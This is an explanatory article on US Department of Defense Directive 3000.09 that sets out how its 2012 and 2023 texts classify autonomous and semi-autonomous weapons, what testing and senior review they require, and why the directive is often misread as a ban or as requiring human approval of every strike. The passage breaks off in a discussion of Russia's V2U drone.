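# What US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 Requires, and Why It Is Mistaken for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons

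## Autonomous weapons, human control and the status of a Pentagon directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with some independence from the people who launch them. The department issued it in November 2012 and issued a rewritten version in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update.

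The directive requires testing, a review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human to approve every strike, though people commonly misread it as doing one or the other. The phrase "human in the loop", the usual shorthand for approval of every strike, does not appear in the text.

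Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls both readings myths. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he recalls that before the rewrite many people in the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while outside advocacy groups seemed to imagine that the Pentagon had a stockpile of killer robots. He wants the military to adopt more autonomy and is defending his own office's work, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reads the policy the same way. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". On approval of each strike, a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that "human judgment" does not mean manual control of the weapon. A person must assess the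 surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

### What a directive is

A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department. Under the current rules, in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).) Only the secretary or the deputy secretary may approve a directive, except for some charters for subordinate offices. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text as deputy secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text in the same post.

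Directive 3000.09 binds the whole department, including the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, but nobody outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. The department's own rules require it to put any requirements for the public or other agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government publishes regulations that have the force of law.

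The department can write, change and cancel a directive by itself, whereas a statute requires Congress and a treaty requires agreement between states. The responsible office must check every year that each directive still fits the law and the current administration's policies, and it should update or cancel each one within ten years. The Department of Defense (2012) text was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department had reissued it or certified it as current. Once a reissue is drafted, internal comment, legal review and editing take 160 working days on the standard timetable, which officials can shorten for a priority. The secretary can also act more quickly by issuing a policy memorandum, which is outside this process and which the public cannot normally read on the department's website.

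Under the 2026 rules, a directive of this kind can be no longer than twelve pages and cannot contain procedures. The 2023 text is about twice that length, and much of it sets out what reviewers must verify. Unless the department grants itself a waiver, a successor would have to cut some of that material, perhaps moving it to an instruction, a lower-ranking document that an under secretary can approve.

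This is why critics who want firm limits, such as Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, have urged the United States to adopt a national law on autonomous weapons and work for a treaty, rather than asking for a better directive. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacted such rules, a deputy secretary could not set them aside.

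Autonomous weapons would still be subject to law if the directive were revoked. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz argued that human involvement in battlefield decisions has nothing to do with the directive. He attributed it to the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, which require commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians and keep harm proportionate whatever weapon they use. He slightly overstates the point, since the directive does require designers to leave room for human judgment. But he is right about the source of the legal duty, and right that the directive is mostly about how a weapon moves from design into service.

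### Who selects the target

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements", even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". (The 2012 text, in passages reprinted by Lawfare, called this class "human-supervised".) A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

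A supervised weapon is therefore a kind of autonomous weapon. The important boundary is between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it depends little on how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to detect, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself into the target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, likewise draws the line at "target judgment".

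Under the directive, selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and not a whole category, such as every tank of a given model. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular tank column has selected its targets, but one who sends it to destroy any tank of a given model it finds has left the selection to the weapon.

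The distinction gets harder to apply once targets move. Just Security's analysis describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one because a human selected the original formation, since it does not specify how close together in space or time a group must stay.

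One imaginary drone shows the classes at work. It carries an explosive charge, a camera and software that recognises military vehicles.

In its first setting, the drone sends pictures to an operator, who selects a particular truck. The drone then flies into that truck, even if the radio link fails. It is semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck. In its second setting, the software selects and attacks vehicles without an operator's approval, but the operator watches a screen and can call off any attack. That makes the drone an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In its third setting, the radio is off, so nobody can stop the drone from attacking the vehicles it selects. That makes it an unsupervised autonomous weapon, though the airframe, charge and software are the same in all three settings.

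Real drones come close to this. According to Just Security's analysis, the US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each target. On that account, the Altius can work in something like the second setting and has worked in the first.

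A drone that has the software for all three settings, but that a unit flies only in the first, seems to fit the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. The rules on senior review give more weight to intention, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which the department intends it to function as an autonomous one. Commanders may not switch or modify a weapon to work outside the exempt uses without specific approval.

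The directive defines autonomous weapons broadly. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds similar definitions at the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and notes that they include the rapid-firing guns most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. Ships have carried such guns for decades, and a ban on everything inside the definition would have covered them, which is one reason to doubt that the Pentagon meant to write one. Some campaigners avoid this problem by using a narrower term. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* defines a *lethal* autonomous weapon as one that targets human beings, so the mandate for human control that it favours would not apply to missile defences.

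### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses different terms from the directive's. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each engagement, "on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the weapon acts and no one can intervene. Some sources match these phrases to the official classes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) does so for one class, giving "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's analysis pairs "on the loop" with the operator-supervised class but describes the match as rough.

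The phrase "human in the loop" fits ordinary guided missiles least well. The directive counts many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the intended targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. After launch, no human is in the loop. Horowitz gave Schneider the example of a pilot who fires at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No one can call the missile back, even if the radar is on the roof of a school.

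An essay in the magazine Providence uses another missile, the AMRAAM, to show that "human in the loop" is ambiguous. US fighter pilots have fired the AMRAAM at aircraft since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft by radar and releases the missile, which later switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. The human is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it means only the steering. People who promise a human in the loop seldom specify which they mean. The essay also argues that the phrase is the wrong starting point, because it treats the machine's task as settled and leaves only the question of where to put the person.

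Someone "in the loop" approves each engagement, but the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole formation with one decision and leave the weapon to engage the targets in it. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes that under the 2012 text a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous even if a human can override it. A weapon with a human "on the loop" is therefore autonomous in the official terms, although the phrase sounds like a category between autonomous and not.

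"Out of the loop", finally, suggests that no human decided anything. Under the directive, people still authorise the use of force and activate the weapon, and they must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Horowitz would drop all three phrases for autonomous weapons because, he argues, they imply that a human continuously watches each weapon, which is not true even of existing conventional weapons. He accepts one exception, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy that promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

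### Tool-only limits

The misreading matters outside military circles because it affects the case for a tool-only limit on artificial intelligence, a rule under which an AI system may inform human decisions or carry them out but may not take consequential actions on its own. People who propose such a limit look to military policy because armed forces have unusually strong reasons to let machines act at machine speed. If even they had agreed to require a human decision before every strike, it would be hard to argue that governments could never accept the same restraint elsewhere. This reasoning depends on claims like the Future of Life Institute's statement that today's drones "already keep a human in the loop", but that statement describes how forces operate their drones, not what a rule requires. The imaginary drone would meet a tool-only limit only in its first setting, while the directive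 could permit all three, given the required testing and any senior review.

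## What the directive requires in its 2012 and 2023 versions

The imaginary drone would have to meet a design standard and pass a series of tests before the Pentagon could field it in any of its three settings. For some settings, senior officials would also have to approve it, once before formal development and again before fielding. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions set out these requirements, but the 2023 version describes them at greater length and changes several details.

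### What the directive covers

Section 1.1 of the 2023 directive covers weapons from design and development through testing and purchase to use in combat. It applies to lethal and non-lethal force, and to jamming a radar as well as destroying it. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so the drone must meet the design and testing requirements even when it is set so that an operator selects every truck.

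The same section excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, unexploded ordnance and any system that is not a weapon system. An unguided shell has no autonomy to regulate, but a mine explodes without an operator when someone or something sets it off, so exclusion does not show that a weapon lacks autonomy. Other rules may still restrict mines.

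Unlike the 2012 text, the 2023 version explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons, which could matter a good deal for artificial intelligence. Software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to an analyst may fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system. The glossary does not settle whether such software qualifies, because it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary of military terms.

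In a January 2023 briefing reported in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Horowitz said the directive does not cover science and technology work. The article describes this as the phase of laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. His remark is accurate for the senior review, which a programme faces only when it is about to enter formal development, but too broad for the directive as a whole, since section 1.1 includes design and testing.

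### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Most of the public argument is about the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in section 1.2.a of the 2023 version and paragraph 4.a of the 2012 version. The standard requires designers to leave room for judgment, but it does not specify how much judgment anyone must use or when. Because it mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from the officer who orders an attack rather than the person at the controls.

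Neither text defines "appropriate levels". The fullest official explanation is in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of the same weapon. For defences such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, less human involvement may be more appropriate because the machine reacts faster and more accurately than a gunner. The government expected such situations to become more common as autonomous functions improved, so the standard could permit less human involvement over time without a change in wording.

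The paper also separates judgment from control. The United States argued that an operator who controls every part of a weapon, but presses the approval button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike, exercises little or no judgment. Automation can also take control away from a person and still serve that person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system does what the pilot wants by taking over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control once the danger has passed.

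The button example is a fair objection to treating a human in the loop as a guarantee of careful decisions, because an operator who presses the button reflexively would still satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike. It does not show how much judgment is enough when nobody approves individual strikes. The paper describes the directive's standard as "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

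The US government gave two examples of how people might exercise judgment without choosing each target. They could confine a weapon to an area that is itself a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as they would aim artillery at it. Or they could program the weapon to detect a signal that civilian objects do not normally produce, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) goes further and counts as a use of autonomy engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

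According to the March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer, human judgment means broad human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" the military will use a weapon. For example, a commander might send a drone into a particular valley for one hour to destroy air-defence radars. The commander has decided the place, time, purpose and method, and must be satisfied that the attack would be lawful. The drone then finds and attacks the radars without anyone approving the individual strikes. On the official reading, a person has still exercised judgment over the use of force.

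The United States kept this position after the 2023 rewrite. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General under a December 2023 General Assembly resolution, it said that its policies do not use terms such as "meaningful human control" because a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties. It also described draft rules it had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These rules would allow combatants to rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well they expect the function to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is. The draft is not part of the directive, but it gives some idea of what a commander might have to weigh.

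*Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets the standard more strictly, holding that in practice commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand a weapon, intervene in its operation and override it. The 2023 text gives this reading some support. Under section 1.2.a.(3), operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and one of the AI principles in section 1.2.f requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the glossary's definition of autonomous weapons includes, "but is not limited to", operator-supervised weapons. If every autonomous weapon had to let an operator stop each attack, all of them would be operator-supervised and the glossary would not need a separate class.

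### Testing

The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, including those that don't need senior officials' review. Under section 1.2.a.(1), engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specification (verification) and do what users need (validation). Testers must also try the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.

The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, that it is robust enough to limit failures, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted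 the 2012 text and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His conclusion is correct, but the directive sets no maximum, so a weapon that patrols a large stretch of sea for a week could comply if its commander intended that.

Under Section 3, testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and check that the weapon can withstand cyberattack. If it uses AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Testing continues after the initial operational trials, and later changes to the weapon require further testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change how a system operates and so require it to be tested again.

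The directive sets no numerical safety standard, so officials have to judge how safe a weapon must be. Under Section 2.3, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Pentagon must minimise failures but need not eliminate them. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An unintended engagement is, roughly, an attack on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage.

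### Commanders and operators

Under section 1.2.b, anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of these weapons must take care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when forces may fire. Section 2.12 also requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US military operations, to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, operator training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If officials approved the imaginary drone only for its first setting, a commander could not decide mid-campaign to let it choose which trucks to attack.

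Under section 2.9, the military services must certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise judgment, and must periodically review that training to make sure people understand what a system can and cannot do. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. These requirements stem partly from past accidents. In 2018, the United States told the UN talks that studies of such accidents, including cases in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, had found that many failures came from operator error and that better training could have prevented mistakes.

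The services must also have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, including those that do not need senior review (section 2.9.c).

### Senior review

Section 1.2.c requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, unless it fits one of the exemptions. Three officials must approve it before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before fielding, along with the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who replaces the research under secretary.

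Under the directive's glossary, formal development begins at Milestone B, a fixed point in the procurement process, for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. The glossary defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. This includes prototypes sent to units for operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental while using it in operations.

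In the review before development, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment in the military's expected use of the weapon, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and guards against failure and tampering. They also check the plans for testing the weapon and following the AI principles, and they need a preliminary legal review.

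Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that the military has demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise judgment and follow the law. Testing must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or data that could cause failures. A full legal review must also be complete. Neither set of checks requires a person to approve each target.

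On paper, the review is still more than a formality, because the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field a weapon that fails to win approval. It is unclear how often officials have used that power. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review, which could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had waived it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. By the 2019 account, the review had rejected no weapons in a little over six years, although it may have discouraged some proposals.

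One problem with the 2012 text was that it did not explain how to start a review. The 2023 text has programmes send requests to the under secretary for policy. It also creates an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the offices for policy, procurement, law, testing and AI. The group can advise a service on whether its weapon needs review, but it does not make the decision. Officials must also document any conclusion that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement to adding a box to tick in the procurement process.

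### The exemptions

Section 1.2.d lists four kinds of weapon that do not need senior review. They still have to meet the human-judgment standard and pass the required testing.

The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, whether they target people or equipment. It depends on which modes the Pentagon intends to use. The imaginary drone would qualify if the military bought it only to attack trucks that operators select, but not if the military also planned to use the settings in which software selects the targets. The Congressional Research Service primer describes the review as also covering some semi-autonomous weapons, which matches the 2012 text but not the 2023 text.

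Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or vehicles with people in them. These weapons may target only "materiel", or equipment, and only to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, such as a salvo of missiles. The third exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment. The last covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some kinds of electronic jamming.

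The hypothetical drone hunts trucks rather than defending anything, so its second and third settings fit none of these categories. The Pentagon would have to put it through senior review before developing or fielding it with either setting. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets would also need this review, even if an operator supervised it.

### Waivers and modified weapons

Under section 4.2, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need. Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, can ask for a waiver. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process. A separate law now requires the department to tell Congress when it issues a waiver.

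The waiver covers only the review in section 4 and the approvals in section 1.2.c. On the text alone, a deputy secretary could not use it to skip the human-judgment standard, the testing rules in section 3 or the general duty of legal review in section 2.9.c. Without the review and approvals, though, there might be nobody outside the programme to check in detail whether the weapon met those requirements.

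Under section 1.2.c.(2), a weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Suppose officials approved the imaginary drone to select armoured vehicles in open desert. If the Army later wanted it to select trucks in cities, it would probably need a new review because both the targets and the environment would have changed. A minor software repair would need testing but probably not a new review. The word "substantially" leaves room for judgment about cases in between.

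A previously non-autonomous weapon also needs review if engineers add autonomy that takes it outside the exemptions. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* reports that Horowitz emphasised this at the 2023 briefing. Human Rights Watch accepts that the rules on modification could answer an old criticism about the first armed drones, which escaped proper review because the military had originally deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

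### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 text "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He attributed the timing to the department's ten-year limit on directives. The comparison below is between the 2023 text and the 2012 text with the Pentagon's minor 2017 amendments.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects targets for a semi-autonomous weapon | A "human operator" | An "operator", whom the glossary defines as a person |
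| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a whole type of target |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Defence of places and vehicles with people in them | Exemption for supervised weapons | The same, with an extension to weapons elsewhere on a network |
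| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exemption for supervised weapons that target equipment |
| Armed drones that lose contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on board must not select new targets | No separate clause |
| Senior reviewers | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | The policy under secretary and the vice chairman at both stages, with the research under secretary at the first and the acquisition under secretary at the second |
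| Waiver requests | The reviewers may request one, but not for legal review | Any one of four officials may request one, with no exception for legal review in the clause |
| Changes to a weapon after approval | No criteria for a new review | A new review after substantial changes |
| Artificial intelligence | No specific rules | Must follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy |
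| Working group | None | Advises reviewers and the military services |

Some of these changes tighten the rules, such as the new limit on area and the new criteria for reviewing modified weapons. The AI provisions add the principles that the Pentagon's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles require, among other things, that personnel understand the technology well enough and that developers test it for well-defined uses. The AI provisions apply only if a weapon uses AI, as Horowitz told Nextgov (*DOD Official*, 2023), and many weapons can select targets without it. A Pentagon official made the same distinction in the department's own news story (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023) and predicted that AI would play a growing role.

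The 2023 exemptions are looser than those of 2012. The 2012 text exempted defensive weapons at installations with people or aboard crewed vehicles, where, as Scharre explains, someone nearby could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The 2023 text allows the weapon and its supervisor to be in different places. Breaking Defense infers that a weapon with no supervisor on site could still fire if the network failed. That inference may go too far, because the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons. Their design must let operators stop an attack even after a system failure, which the glossary defines to include degraded communications. A weapon that kept firing after its operator lost contact would be hard to fit into that class. Still, remote supervision is more fragile than having a person beside the weapon, because it depends on a communications link.

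The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be wider than it looks. Scharre points out that weapons protecting people are limited to local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks, while this exemption has no such condition. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depended on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has a gun to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even if no senior official had approved the weapon, so long as it did not target people, although tanks usually have people inside. The clause requires an operator to supervise the robot, which limits the scenario, but it does not define how close or how dangerous a threat must be before firing at it counts as defence.

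The 2023 directive drops a 2012 clause on lost communications. The clause required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapon did not start selecting targets by itself if the radio link failed. This was a condition of the exemption from review, though it could be mistaken for a ban when read alone. Paragraph 4.d allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside the exempt categories. Removing the clause changed less than it might seem, because a drone that the Pentagon intends to choose new targets whenever it loses contact has an autonomous mode and needs review under the 2023 text. However, the directive no longer explicitly requires designers to prevent that behaviour when nobody intends it, which leaves them with the general duty to minimise failures.

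The 2023 version also removed a source of the misreading. Paragraph 4.c of the 2012 text stated that certain weapons "may be used" for certain purposes, so a hurried reader could have taken it as a list of everything the Pentagon allowed. Horowitz told reporters that the department wanted to make it clearly a list of exemptions from review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do", according to Defense One. The new wording states that the listed weapons do not require senior review. Neither version prohibits a weapon simply because it is missing from the list.

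### Human Rights Watch's objections

In 2013, Human Rights Watch treated the 2012 text as a moratorium. In its 2023 review, the group acknowledges that the directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon, and it considers this the policy's main failing. Its specific complaints are about the vague human-judgment standard, the waivers and several wording changes.

On the standard, it argues that neither text makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will decide. The directive partly answers the second complaint. Section 4 has the senior officials verify that a weapon meets the standard, and section 2.9 requires the military services to meet it when they design any weapon, exempt or not. The first complaint stands. The US government has explained why it wants a flexible standard, but that flexibility leaves outsiders unable to tell when a weapon allows too little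 judgment. Scharre did not address the objection directly. In his commentary of 6 February 2023, he treats the unchanged phrase as significant because it had been central to the US position at the UN talks, and he thinks changing it would have mattered a great deal.

Scharre's account of the waiver mostly supports Human Rights Watch. He agrees that the clause allows the department to skip the review. He adds that the 2012 text listed the officials who could request a waiver with "and" between them, while the 2023 text uses "or", so in theory one official can now ask without the agreement of the others. The deputy secretary must still approve the request. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz explained the two stages of review at his briefing but did not mention the waiver.

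The 2023 text keeps the phrase "human judgment" but drops "human" before "operator" in the definitions, which could suggest that one machine might now operate another. But the glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch itself notes, and Scharre jokes that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". Horowitz, describing the rewrite in general, told Nextgov that it was largely about "cleaning up language" to make clear what the directive did and did not mean.

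Human Rights Watch objects more strongly to the removal of the word "control". It prefers the word because control covers both a person's decision and the physical ability to act on it, and it notes that US diplomats had repeatedly opposed the term. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing on 30 January 2023 that the department had removed it for "technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The example Human Rights Watch gives is weaker than its general point, because the deleted phrase, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", concerns enemies or hackers taking over a weapon. The 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised people interfering with a weapon. It also still requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to keep "control" over the selection of targets, which is where the word matters most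 for classifying weapons.

Human Rights Watch also finds "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure", and Scharre agrees. In the same review, the group questions why "will" replaced "shall", a change the official attributed to the department's style guide. It also worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers force used against the wrong target but not other accidental harm. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The change probably matters less than Human Rights Watch fears, since both versions of the directive count unacceptable collateral damage as unintended.

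The remaining disagreement is about policy more than wording. Human Rights Watch wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Defense One that the Pentagon believed in "a high bar" for autonomous weapons but not a ban. The 2023 text treats weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target equipment only by excluding them from the exemptions for defensive and non-lethal autonomous weapons. With the approval of the senior officials, the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

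## Six weapons classified under the rules

The six weapons below range from an ordinary guided missile to a cyber tool, and the extreme case is a drone that selects people as targets. Some are Israeli or Russian. The directive binds only the Pentagon, so foreign weapons are classified as if a US service wanted to buy or build them. Most public information about these weapons comes from their makers or from governments at war, so several of the details below are only claims.

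The last column of the table shows what the result would be if the directive banned autonomous weapons or required a person to approve every strike.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review | What people must do | What the misreading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a target the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Select the target and follow launch procedures that keep other objects out of the seeker's view | Allowed, because a person approved the strike |
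| Drone that loses its radio link after the operator chose the target | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the Pentagon intends the drone to pick new targets by itself | Select the target before the link fails | On a strict version, the drone must abort |
| Drone group sent against a tank formation that scatters | Semi-autonomous at launch, unclear afterwards | Only if the Pentagon intends the drones to hunt tanks nobody selected | Select the formation, and arguably select again once it scatters | A person must approve each tank |
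| Munition that searches an area for radars | Autonomous | Yes | Choose the area, the time and the kind of target, and judge the attack lawful | Banned |
| Drone that finds and attacks people without a link | Autonomous | Yes | The same, with people as the kind of target | Banned |
| Cyber tool that selects its own targets | None, because the directive excludes it | No | Nothing under the directive, though other rules may apply | Banned, or a person must approve each target |

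### Targets that an operator has chosen

The misreading leads to the correct classification only for the missile. Like the imaginary drone in its first setting, the drone that loses its link belongs in the same class as the missile, because its operator had already selected the target.

If the drone lost sight of the chosen truck behind a barn, then found and hit a different truck on the other side, that would be an unintended engagement. It would not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the classification depends on what the Pentagon intends the weapon to attack. If the drone cannot find the chosen truck again, the directive requires it to break off the attack, since it has no radio to ask an operator.

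Armies already use drones like this. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the Ukrainian military was deploying AI-enabled drones that attack pre-selected targets by themselves, to reduce the drones' vulnerability to jamming. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons, similar guidance can keep a drone on a moving target that an operator picked, even when jamming or hills block the signal. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and detonate after losing contact, according to Just Security. If the Pentagon followed the strict version of the misreading, its drones would have to abort when they lost contact with their operators, which is the situation this software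 is designed for.

### Radar hunters

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds something to attack. Just Security describes it as able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and considers it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That seems too cautious for a Harpy sent to attack any enemy radars transmitting in an area. "Enemy radars" is a general class of target, which the directive's glossary expressly distinguishes from a specific group, so the operator has chosen only the area and the type of target, and the Harpy selects the individual radar.

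A US version would need senior review. Radars are equipment, but the exemptions for weapons that target equipment cover only supervised defence and non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Neither applies to a munition that seeks out radars and destroys them. If senior officials approved it, a commander could launch it without anyone confirming individual radars, similar to the US government's example of a weapon that detects radar signals.

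The same munition could also be semi-autonomous. If a crew knows of one radar on a particular hill and launches the munition so that it is unlikely to detect any other, the crew has selected the target. The seeker is the same in both cases, so a weapon's sensors and software alone do not determine its class.

### The V2U

Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on Russia's V2U drone in June 2025. According to the agency, the drone's "key feature" is its ability to search for and select targets with artificial intelligence (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead and a computing module from the US company Nvidia. But it also had a router with a Ukrainian SIM card, through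 which an operator could fly it by hand over the mobile network. If an operator flew a V2U by hand all the way to its target, the drone would not be acting autonomously, and the directive might not cover it at all, since it excludes munitions that an operator steers manually.

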